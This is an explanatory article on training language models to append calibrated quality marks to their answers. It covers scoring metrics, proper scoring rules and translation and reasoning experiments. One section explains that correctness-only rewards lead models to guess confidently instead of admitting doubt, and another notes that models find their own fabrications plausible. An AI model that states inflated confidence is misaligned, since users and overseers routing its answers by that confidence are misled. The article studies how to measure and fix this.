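# Self-assessment in a single generation pass: language models that append a quality mark to their own output

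## How models generate text and how confidence is scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers whether or not the answers are right. One response is to train the model to end its output with a quality mark, a short signal of how good that output is. The mark may be a grade, a tag, a written probability such as 0.8, or a reserved symbol whose probability a program reads. The model produces the mark in the same run as the answer, so nobody has to send it a second question or run a second model as a checker. How far the mark can be trusted depends partly on how the model generates text and what its training rewards. It also depends on how trust is measured, and researchers have borrowed tools from weather forecasting to measure it.

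### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the size of that vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Each token's result is its next-token probability, which estimates how likely it is to come next.

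Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer version. Suppose it picks "all". The input is now "So long and thanks for all", and the distribution shifts: "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.77. The loop runs until the model produces a special end token. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the steps:

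P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

In the example, the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

A language model computes each token's probability from all the earlier tokens, which makes a quality mark possible. When the mark comes after the answer, the model computes it from the question, any reasoning, and the exact answer it sampled. A mark placed before the answer could reflect only the difficulty of the question.

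The probability of the answer's own tokens is a flawed substitute for the mark as a measure of confidence. High probability means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ puts it, because the model estimates how often a passage would occur in text, and a popular misconception occurs often. A correct answer's probability is also divided among its possible wordings ("Darwin", "Charles Darwin", "It was Darwin"), so each wording may look doubtful on its own. Token probabilities also depend on a setting called temperature, a number by which the program divides the scores before the softmax. In the textbook example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95, although the model has no new information about the sentence.

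### What training rewards

Models learn these probabilities in pretraining. The training program trains them on enormous amounts of text and, at each position, penalizes them by the negative logarithm of the probability they assigned to the actual next token. In the example, the penalty is −ln 0.44, or 0.82, if the next token was "all" and about 2.5 if it was "that".

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same penalty to a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. Developers pair prompts with the responses they want. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) writes the loss as the sum of −log P over the tokens of each desired response, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of that response. At this stage, a model that only continues text starts to answer questions. Developers who want a quality mark can add one to the end of every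 example response, and the model then learns to predict the mark like any other token.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model generates its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely, so no example responses are needed. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe. Its RLVR training used about 30,000 prompts. About half were mathematics problems, where the checker compared the final answer with the known one, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program can test. A correct response earned a fixed reward and any other response earned 0. In both cases, a penalty was subtracted for drifting too far from the starting model. Most later work sets the reward at 1 or 0. For the smaller of the two *Tulu 3* models, which has 8 billion parameters, accuracy on a set of school mathematics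 problems rose from 84.3% to 87.6%.

Such a reward gives a model no reason to admit doubt. Let p be the chance that the model's best guess is right. A guess earns p on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing earns more whenever p is above zero. Writing a confidence next to the answer doesn't change the reward, so a wrong answer earns 0 whether the stated confidence is 0.99 or 0.05. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that guessing scores better than abstaining under any grading scheme that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined grade this way. The incentive therefore also applies outside RLVR, to anyone who tunes a model for a leaderboard. Developers can change it by adding a score for the stated confidence to the reward.

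### Four measures

Write q for the confidence attached to an answer and a for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally,

P(a = 1 | q = v) = v, for every v between 0 and 1.

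A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and so on. Calibration depends on both the forecaster and the set of cases, so a forecaster who is calibrated on one kind of question may not be on another.

No finite test can check the condition exactly, because too few answers share precisely the same confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) approximates it. Guo and colleagues sort the answers into bins of equal width by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the bins' sizes:

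ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, acc is the fraction correct, and conf is the mean confidence. The best value is zero.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and again lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (qᵢ − aᵢ)²

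AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the area under a curve that plots, for each confidence cut-off, the share of right answers above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. Equivalently, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half.

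AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

### Why honesty needs a proper scoring rule

Training a model on a confidence score will teach it to exaggerate if the formula rewards exaggeration. A scoring rule is a function S(q, a) that assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster who believes the true probability is p can do no better on average than to report p, and strictly proper if every other report does worse on average. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the score as a reward to maximize. Most recent authors treat it as a loss to minimize, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes, and the Brier score above follows this convention.

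A line of algebra shows that the Brier score qualifies. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score for reporting q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not involve q, and the first is zero only when q = p. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference |q − a|, then at p = 0.7 the penalty for an honest report of 0.7 would average 0.42, while the penalty for a report of 1 would average only 0.30. A model trained on that formula would learn to report certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

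The logarithmic loss used in pretraining and fine-tuning is also strictly proper, as Aboulalaâ points out. If a tag for "correct" follows 70% of a certain kind of answer in the training examples, the loss is lowest when the model gives that tag a probability of 0.7 after such answers. Kalai and colleagues argue similarly that if rescaling a pretrained model's probabilities would lower the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum, so a well-trained model should show little miscalibration of that kind. They reprint OpenAI's 2023 histograms for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. GPT-4's reinforcement learning relied heavily on human preferences, so this is only indirect evidence about RLVR.

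### Ten answers, scored three ways

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It marks five answers 0.9, and four of them are right. It marks the other five 0.5, and two of them are right.

For the ECE, the first group has a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the second has 0.5 and 0.4. Both gaps are 0.1, so their weighted average, the ECE, is 0.10. For the Brier score, the four right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, the wrong one contributes 0.81, and each of the five answers at 0.5 contributes 0.25, right or wrong. The sum is 2.10, and dividing by ten gives 0.21. For the AUROC, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 2, and the other 10 are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

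Suppose another model also gets six of the ten right but marks every answer 0.6. Its confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24, and its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is tied.

| Marks on ten answers, six right | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five (four right), 0.5 on five (two right) | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| The same answers, marks lowered to 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
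| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The uniform marks are perfectly calibrated but useless for telling good answers from bad. Similarly, a forecast that just repeats the historical average for the date is, in Gneiting and Raftery's terms, calibrated by construction but often lacks sharpness, meaning that its predictions are not very definite. The ECE cannot detect this, so a training objective that used only the ECE could reach zero with a single constant mark. The Brier score does reflect the difference. Lowering the first model's marks to 0.8 and 0.4 repairs its calibration but improves its Brier score by only 0.01, whereas its ability to separate the two groups improves the score by 0.04.

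Small samples can also make calibration look worse than it is. Five answers can have an accuracy of 0.8 or 1.0 but not 0.9, so a group of five marked 0.9 shows a gap of at least 0.1 between confidence and accuracy, however good the model is. The same minimum applies to five answers marked 0.5. The first model's ECE of 0.10 is therefore the lowest possible with those marks and is not evidence of overconfidence.

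AUROC and ECE can also rank methods differently on real data. Damani and colleagues used RLVR to train a model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and tested several ways of scoring confidence in its answers. The average probability of the answer's own tokens ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its ECE was 0.36. A linear classifier reading the model's internal state had a much better ECE of 0.10, but its AUROC of 0.55 was barely above guessing. Either method could therefore look clearly better if a paper reported only one of the two measures.

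### Two uses for a confidence score

In selective answering, a system gives only the answers whose confidence exceeds a threshold and withholds the rest or passes them to a person. With a threshold of 0.7, the first model above would answer half the questions and get 80% of those right, compared with 60% if it answered every question. The model with uniform marks can only answer everything or nothing.

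The right threshold depends on the penalty for a mistake. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and scoring it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and minus t/(1 − t) for a mistake. Answering then has a positive expected score exactly when the probability of being right is greater than t. A mistake loses 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0.6 it loses 1.5 points, so the first model scores 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 points by giving only its answers marked 0.9, and 6 − 6 = 0 by answering everything.

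Ranking alone is enough here if the operator has questions with known answers and can use them to find a good threshold by trial. Without such questions, the operator has to take the confidence scores at face value, and calibration becomes essential. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain that overconfidence is a practical problem because systems route answers by stated confidence, so a confident error passes through the filter meant to catch it.

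Best-of-N selection uses extra computation to sample N answers to the same question, then scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a separate reward model, a network trained to rate responses, but the model's own quality mark can be used instead. The sampling has to be random, because always choosing the most likely token would produce the same answer N times. If a model is right 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, eight attempts include at least one right answer about 94% of the time. Selecting with a perfect score would therefore raise accuracy to about 94%, while a score that is the same for every answer would leave it at 30%.

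Best-of-N also requires marks that distinguish between answers to the same question, which the usual AUROC does not measure. If a model gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.5 to every answer to a hard one, its marks rank right answers above wrong ones quite well when pooled over many questions, and they are useful for selective answering. But they cannot help choose among eight answers to the same question, because all eight have the same mark.

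## What counts as self-assessment in the same pass

A score can help choose among eight answers to the same question only if it depends on the answer, and the definition of a quality mark starts from this dependence. Write x for the input, y for the complete output, including any reasoning the model wrote on the way, and θ for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A quality mark is a signal q about y that comes from the distribution

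p_θ(q | x, y)

in the same generation that produced y. The weights must be the ones that wrote y, and nobody may add text between y and q. The program can sample q as text or read its probability without sampling it. Accuracy plays no part in the definition. A model that ends every answer with "0.9" produces quality marks, though useless ones.

In *Mind the Generation Process*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) sort confidence estimates by the text they depend on: the question alone, the question with part of an answer, or the question with a complete answer. Quality marks belong to the last type. In all three, confidence is the probability that the model's answer is correct, given that text. To label training examples for the first two types, they let the model finish its answer several times and take the share of correct answers. A complete answer leaves nothing to sample, so its label is 1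 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.

### Signals that resemble a quality mark

Some translation systems carry a quality tag in the input, where it asks for good output instead of judging it. The model then generates from p(y | x, q), and asking for the best quality doesn't guarantee getting it. Developers can build either kind of model from the same scored examples by moving the score from one end to the other, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

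p(q | x, y) = p(y | x, q) × p(q | x) / p(y | x)

A program could extract a judgment from a model trained with quality tags in its input, but it would have to compute the output's probability under every possible tag. A model trained to write the tag after its output gives the judgment directly.

A forecast made before the answer comes from p(q | x). *IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to make such a forecast while it reads the prompt. The method appends a special token to the prompt, and a small classifier turns the model's internal state at that token into a probability that the answer will be good. Extra weights, less than 1% of the model's size, act only on the special token. The program keeps this token out of the memory the model uses to generate the answer, so the forecast does not affect the answer.

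On general-knowledge and mathematics questions, the forecast had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.76 for DeBERTa-v3-large, a separate text classifier. A system can use the forecast to send hard questions to a larger model before the small one writes anything, which isn't possible with a quality mark because the mark comes after the answer. In the tests, this cut calls to the larger model by up to half at equal reliability, under the simplifying assumption that the larger model never fails. But the forecast doesn't depend on the answer, so it can't help choose the best of several answers to the same question (best-of-N selection). Since the forecast reaches a high AUROC without using the answer, a quality mark's high AUROC over many questions is weak evidence that the model checks what it wrote.

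A second prompt to the same model comes much closer to a quality mark. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) repeat the question, show the model its proposed answer and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. They use the probability of (A) as the score and call it P(True). *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) uses a version that adds up the probabilities of several spellings of "True" and "False" and takes the share that goes to "True". As with a quality mark, the same weights produce the answer and the score, and the score depends on the answer; the only differences are the added text and the restart.

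Those two differences affect what the score means. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a language model has no explicit way to tell whether it wrote the text it is given. A second prompt can therefore score anyone's answer. In a single pass the model can't tell either, but the answer is always its own. P(True) also depends on what the prompt contains. It was poorly calibrated when the prompt had only the question and answer, and better calibrated when worked examples were included.

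The probability of the answer's own words, p(y | x), comes from the same model and pass as the answer and requires no extra computation. However, it favors typical text over correct text, and it favors short answers because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested this measure with Google's PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The AUROC was 0.40, below the 0.50 expected from guessing. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens, which reduces the length bias, raised it only to 0.50, while using a second prompt reached 0.74.

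Like a quality mark, a separate verifier's score may depend on x and y, but it comes from other weights or an ordinary program. Some verifiers also use information the model lacks, such as the results of running the code in a test suite.

### Hard cases

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, train models to write a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a long factual answer. Each score depends on the question, the earlier sentences and their scores, and the sentence it follows, so it is a quality mark on that sentence. The model then generates the rest of the answer with that score in its context, so a low score on the second sentence can change the third, much as a quality tag in the input would.

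The training reward compares each score with a fact-checker's rating of the sentence, using a logarithmic formula that penalizes confident errors heavily. In the main experiment, a frozen copy of the original model rated the sentences against reference texts during training, and GPT-4o rated them in the tests. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rank correlation between scores and ratings was 0.63 on the main test set. LUQ, an earlier method that samples several answers and measures their agreement, reached 0.57 and took about 20 times as long in a timing test with another model. The untrained model's scores were close to the average rating, which gave it a lower calibration error than the trained model (0.06 against 0.08). But its rank correlation was only 0.09, so its scores were almost useless for finding the wrong sentences.

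Zhang and colleagues also checked whether earlier scores influence later ones. They gave the trained model a fixed text written by the untrained model and had it fill in only the scores. When they hid the earlier scores, the rank correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and the calibration error rose from 0.025 to 0.044. They state in the main text that earlier scores don't affect the model's confidence, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format, since the model had learned from text that always included the scores. This test also falls outside the definition of a quality mark, because the trained model was acting as a separate verifier of text it hadn't written.

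Other models write an analysis, z, between the answer and the mark. CREDO, the token readout of Fan and colleagues, has this format. So does *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), where the model reasons, answers, reasons about that answer and gives a verdict. The mark comes from p(q | x, y, z), and this is still a single pass because the model generates z itself. If the analysis leads the model to replace its answer, the new answer becomes y and the mark has to come after it.

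The analysis may improve the mark less than one would expect. When Fan and colleagues trained CREDO without it, the ECE on mathematics rose from 0.094 to 0.096 and the AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.90. Answer accuracy fell more, from 75.3% to 70.9%. These figures come from one training run per version.

A mark doesn't have to appear in the text. In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) read the probability of a reserved token at the end of the answer without ever sampling the token. The model computes that probability whether or not the token is sampled, so readouts of this kind satisfy the definition.

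Some models learn to write quality marks that users never receive. In *Post-Completion Learning for Language Models*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a model to follow each answer with an evaluation and a predicted score. This training is meant to improve the answers. In use, the program stops the model at the marker between the answer and the evaluation, so users receive only the answer and the evaluation requires no extra computation.

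*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest borderline case. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on 7,500 school mathematics problems from their GSM8K collection. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem from this generator, labeled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the labels. The verifier was also a language model. It made its prediction by scaling and shifting the score of one reserved token, with one parameter for each operation, and continued to predict text with the other tokens. Its training loss added the squared error of the label prediction to the usual next-token loss, which worked better than training on the labels alone. Starting from the generator's weights also worked slightly better than starting from the pretrained model.

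Cobbe and colleagues' model scores solutions by the same mechanism as a token readout, but it is a separate verifier because a different set of weights wrote the solutions. They used two networks because the generator's solutions became less diverse when they trained it for more than two epochs, or passes through the data, though they add that the two could in principle be combined. The verifier can still generate text, and if it wrote a solution itself, its score for that solution would be a quality mark. When a verifier with 6 billion parameters chose among 100 solutions from a generator of the same size, the pair slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters that answered once.

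### Whether a mark can add information

A model that marks its answer has the same weights and the same input as when it answered. It may seem that the mark can't add anything, because if the weights contained a reason to doubt the answer, the model should have used it to give a better one. Information theory supports part of this argument. Let w be the true answer. The model generates y from x, θ and random numbers, and then q from x, y, θ and perhaps more random numbers. The truth enters at no point except through x and θ, so

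I(w ; y, q | x, θ) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. To someone who already knew everything that follows from the input and the weights, the answer and the mark would both be uninformative about the world. Fei and colleagues cite a similar claim from earlier work, that self-improvement cannot create information that is absent from the model.

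Users have x and y but can't work out what the weights imply about them, so the relevant quantity for them is I(w ; q | x, y), which can be well above zero. Suppose the weights support two answers to a question, "Darwin" with probability 0.8 and "Wallace" with probability 0.2, and that these probabilities are calibrated. Before the program samples an answer from them, the best forecast of a right answer is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Afterwards, the best mark is 0.8 for "Darwin" and 0.2 for "Wallace". Over many such questions, the Brier score improves from 0.22 to 0.16 and the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.72. The scores improve because the model now has a particular answer to assess, even though it has learned nothing more about biology. With one-word answers like these, the probability of the word itself would work equally well as a mark.

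The mark also comes after more computation. A model does a fixed amount of work per token, and writing out a solution lets it build on intermediate results. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give the final answer immediately, it solved 5.2% of the problems, compared with 20.6% when it wrote the steps first, although the problems contained the same facts both times. Checking an answer can also take less work than finding it. Factoring 8,633 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 is right. Kadavath and colleagues found some support for this in larger models, whose answers with a P(True) above 0.5 exceeded their overall accuracy by a wider margin.

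A model may be unable to use the knowledge in its weights to judge its answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training a model to give better answers did not improve its judgments of them as much, even on the same task. Training it only to judge made its answers about as good as training it to answer did. Judging therefore seems to be a partly distinct skill that needs its own training. This training also teaches the model things that are of little use for answering. For example, a model can learn from graded examples of its own work that it gets half of a certain kind of problem wrong, which improves the mark even if it can't improve the answer.

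Models vary in how much their confidence estimates improve as they write more of an answer. Han and colleagues measured confidence while models answered GSM8K problems. For Llama 2 13B, the AUROC rose from 0.74 after the first paragraph to 0.78 after the next-to-last. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.67 to 0.65, so the additional text did not help.

None of these gains comes from new evidence about the world. If the training text repeated a false date, the model may give that date, review it and mark it as correct. Kadavath and colleagues observed that models tend to find their own answers plausible, and that models of every size could more easily sort smaller models' answers into right and wrong. They also trained a model to estimate the probability that it knew the answer to a question. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the estimate rose from 18% to 78%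 when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. A model that marks its answer immediately after writing it receives no such article. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) cites several studies of the weaknesses of self-checking, which external information can remedy, and notes that models have particular trouble detecting their own fabrications.

### What each method costs

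Adding a quality mark takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the question and answer and stored the intermediate results, so it only has to compute the new tokens. A token readout needs at most one additional token. Yang and colleagues describe a variant that needs none, because it reads the reserved token's probability at the step where the model ends its answer. In training, however, the model occasionally generated the reserved token at that step and kept writing, which made training less stable. A written score takes a few tokens, and the number for a written analysis depends on its length.

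The compute a second prompt adds depends on how much text the model has to generate in response. Yang and colleagues estimate that generating a solution and then a verification under a separate prompt doubles the compute per sample. A one-word verdict takes much less, since the model can process the tokens of the question and answer in parallel and generate a single token.

A second model needs its own training and memory and has to read the whole text, but developers can choose its size. Cobbe and colleagues got much better results from a large generator with a small verifier than from a small generator with a large verifier, so the scoring model can be smaller than the generator. They suspect that their verifiers often relied on fairly coarse clues instead of checking each solution thoroughly.

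For one short answer, the differences hardly matter, but best-of-N selection multiplies them by N. The table assumes eight solutions of 1,000 tokens each.

| Method | Extra tokens generated | Other work at the time of use |
|---|---|---|
| Token readout | 8 at most | None |
| Analysis of 200 tokens, then a token readout | About 1,600 | None |
| Second prompt, one-word verdict | 8 | The same model rereads about 8,000 tokens |
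| Second prompt, 1,000 tokens of reasoning | About 8,000 | The same model rereads about 8,000 tokens |
| Second model that outputs a score | None | Another model reads about 8,000 tokens |

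## Marks that reproduce an outside judge's score

A model can learn to write quality marks by imitating a judge, which is any outside source of grades for text, such as another neural network or a collection of human labels. The judge scores the training examples, a program turns each score into a token and appends it to the text, and the model trains on the result. After training, nobody needs to run the judge, because the model writes its output and then the token it predicts the judge would have given.

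Let b be the token for the judge's score of output y on input x. Each training example adds one term to the usual loss,

−log p_θ(b | x, y),

which is strictly proper, so the model's probabilities for b estimate how likely the judge is to give each score. The mark reflects quality only as far as the judge's scores do. The advantage is that the method works on almost any kind of text. Marks trained on correctness need answers that a program can check, whereas a judge can also score a translation or a piece of advice.

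### A translator that grades its translations

Machine translation had good automatic judges early. A quality-estimation model takes a source sentence and its translation and predicts the score human raters would give the translation, without using a reference translation. Best-of-N selection can use such a model, but then a second large network has to process every candidate.

In *Quality-Aware Translation Models*, Tomani, Vilar and colleagues (2023) trained a translation model to score its own output. Their judge was MetricX-QE, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and their translator had 551 million. They ran the judge over the whole training set of 295.8 million English–German sentence pairs and divided the range of scores into ten bins with equal numbers of pairs, because unbalanced bins had biased the model toward the most frequent label in early experiments. They labeled the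 bins from 0 (worst) to 9 (best) and appended each pair's digit to its translation in square brackets, as the suffix [b].

A 9 therefore means that the judge's score for the translation would probably fall in the top tenth of the training set. The mark ranks the translation against those sentence pairs and doesn't indicate a fixed level of quality. The model learned to grade using training-set translations it had not written, and only later graded its own.

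Ignoring the suffixes, Tomani and colleagues found that the model translated as well as an otherwise identical one trained without them. It learned to write the suffix within 500 training steps and almost never left it out afterwards. In trials with 2 to 20 bins, most of the improvement came from going from two bins to five. Letters and rare tokens worked as well as digits.

To measure accuracy, Tomani and colleagues had the model predict marks for English–German translations from WMT23, the 2023 round of an annual translation competition, and compared them with human ratings. The table gives the correlation for single segments (a sentence or short passage) and for the average scores of whole translation systems, along with a measure of how often a score orders pairs of translations as the human raters did. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to the translation model, and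 BLEU counts word sequences shared with a reference translation.

| Score | Correlation, segments | Correlation, systems | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE, the judge | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.596 |
| The translator's mark | 0.412 | 0.932 | 0.524 |
| The translator's perplexity | 0.213 | 0.722 | 0.504 |
| BLEU | 0.192 | 0.916 | 0.520 |

The mark was almost twice as informative about single segments as the translator's own probabilities, but its correlation was about a third lower than the judge's. Its pairwise accuracy was barely above BLEU's. Other systems had written these translations, so the model was acting as a separate verifier. Tomani and colleagues also had it mark its own translations and compared the marks with the judge's scores. The median score rose steadily from bin to bin, and the model was good at detecting its bad translations.

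Koneru, Huck and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Aware Decoding*, found a similar weakness in a newer translator with 7 billion parameters. On WMT23 English–German, the rank correlation between the translator's average log-probability and human scores was only 0.17. They trained a second copy of the translator on human error annotations to label each token good or bad, which raised the correlation to 0.34. The second copy is a separate verifier, but it can score an unfinished translation and so steer the translator away from an error, whereas a mark at the end of the output comes too late to do this.

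### Choosing one translation from 1,024

Tomani and colleagues then used the marks to select translations. For each sentence, the model sampled 1,024 candidates, each with its mark. A program sorted them by bin and broke ties by z, the log-probability of the bin's token. Candidate i ranks above candidate j if

bᵢ > bⱼ, or bᵢ = bⱼ and zᵢ > zⱼ.

A higher z means higher model confidence in the bin's grade, whether that grade is the best or a middling one, so the tie-break makes most sense in the top bin.

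They compared this with an ordinary translation model that searches for its most probable translation, and with using the judge itself to choose among 1,024 candidates. The last comparison was with a translation model trained with the same suffix attached to the source sentence instead of the translation. In use, this model received the top bin's tag with every sentence and produced a single translation, without sampling or scoring.

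Expert annotators marked the errors in each system's output. In their scheme, a minor error typically counts 1 and a major error 5, so lower scores are better. MetricX and COMET are neural networks that score a translation against a reference, and higher scores are better for both. MetricX is closely related to the judge.

| Method | MetricX | COMET | Human error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable translation | 80.2 | 85.8 | 1.81 |
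| Best of 1,024 by the model's mark | 82.0 | 86.5 | 2.07 |
| Best of 1,024 by the judge | 83.3 | 86.9 | 1.50 |
| Quality tag in the input | 82.3 | 87.1 | 1.43 |

Choosing by the mark improved both automatic scores, but human readers rated the translations lower. By Tomani and colleagues' significance test, the two improvements in the human score are reliable, while the deterioration could be chance. Even so, generating 1,024 samples per sentence and choosing by the mark brought no benefit to human readers, and the method that needed the least computation had the best human score.

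COMET's developers trained it on the same human ratings as MetricX, and Tomani and colleagues warn that the two metrics may share biases. COMET may therefore be a less fair check than it had seemed when the only consideration was that nobody had optimized for it. COMET scores led to the wrong conclusion about whether the mark helped, even though the result was statistically significant.

Simply filtering the training data with the judge achieved much of the same gain. Tomani and colleagues discarded the worse half of the training pairs by MetricX-QE score and trained an ordinary translator on the rest. This raised its COMET score from 85.8 to 87.0, about as high as with the input tag. On this filtered data, choosing by the mark scored 86.7, below the ordinary translator. They collected no human ratings for these models.

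Tomani and colleagues also tried the input tag and the mark together, but the combination worked less well than either alone. Both came from the same judge's score for the same sentence pair, so the model could work out the mark from the tag without using the translation. They suspect something similar. They had made the mark a multiple of the tag's number to prevent copying, but a model can learn that relation too.

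### Shortening the list for minimum Bayes risk

The mark was more useful for discarding weak candidates than for picking a winner. Minimum Bayes risk decoding samples M translations and chooses the one most similar, on average, to all the others:

h = argmax over y of (1/M) Σᵣ u(y, r)

Here y and r both range over the sampled translations, and u measures how similar two translations are. The idea is that the samples stand in for the translations people might write, so a translation close to many of them is a safe choice. Tomani and colleagues used BLEURT, another neural network, for u. The method makes M × (M − 1) comparisons per sentence, or 2,450 for 50 candidates and 20 for 5.

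In the version with marks, the model sampled 1,024 translations, kept the M with the best marks and applied minimum Bayes risk decoding to those. With M = 5, it reached a COMET score of 87.0, compared with 85.7 for 5 unfiltered samples. Unfiltered lists needed about 50 candidates to approach 87.0, so filtering by mark reduced the number of pairwise comparisons more than a hundredfold.

| Minimum Bayes risk with | COMET, 5 candidates | COMET, 50 candidates | Human error score, 50 candidates |
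|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples | 85.7 | 86.8 | 1.41 |
| Samples filtered by the mark | 87.0 | 87.5 | 1.45 |
| Samples from the model with an input tag | 86.9 | 87.4 | 1.36 |

The human scores are less favorable to the mark. With 50 candidates, filtering raised COMET by 0.7, but human raters scored the translations slightly worse than those from ordinary minimum Bayes risk decoding (1.45 against 1.41, where lower is better). There are no human scores for 5 candidates, where the reduction in comparisons is greatest, so the case for the hundredfold reduction rests on COMET, which had disagreed with the human scores at 50. The reduction also applies only to comparisons. The model still had to write 1,024 translations to fill a list of 5, whereas the model with the input tag had to write only 5.

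Still, 1.45 is far better than the 2.07 from using the same marks to pick the winner. Keeping the top 50 of 1,024 candidates relies less on the mark than keeping only the top one, and the final choice among the 50 depends on similarity to other candidates. A translation that gets a high mark by mistake is unlikely to be the one most similar to the rest.

### Predicting a chatbot judge's scores

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, trained models to predict the grades that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would give their answers to open-ended requests. After each answer, the model writes five whole numbers from 0 to 9, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 receives the answer without these numbers and scores it on the same five scales. The method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE), alternates between two training phases.

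The reinforcement learning phase trains the answer and the marks together. The model writes eight responses to each prompt. A response with missing or unreadable marks earns −1. Any other response earns

0.7 × (h + c + k)/27 + 0.3 × (1 − d/9)²,

where h, c and k are GPT-5.4's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and d is the average gap between the model's five marks and GPT-5.4's. The first term rewards good answers and the second rewards accurate marks. Complexity and verbosity count only in the second, because more of either is not always better.

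The square in the second term discourages hedging. If the judge is equally likely to give 2 or 8 on a single scale, then without the square, predicting 2, 5 or 8 earns the same average of 0.67. With the square, predicting 5 earns 0.44, while predicting 2 or 8 earns an average of 0.56. The model therefore learns to predict one of the likely scores rather than a value between them, so its mark is not an average of the scores it expects.

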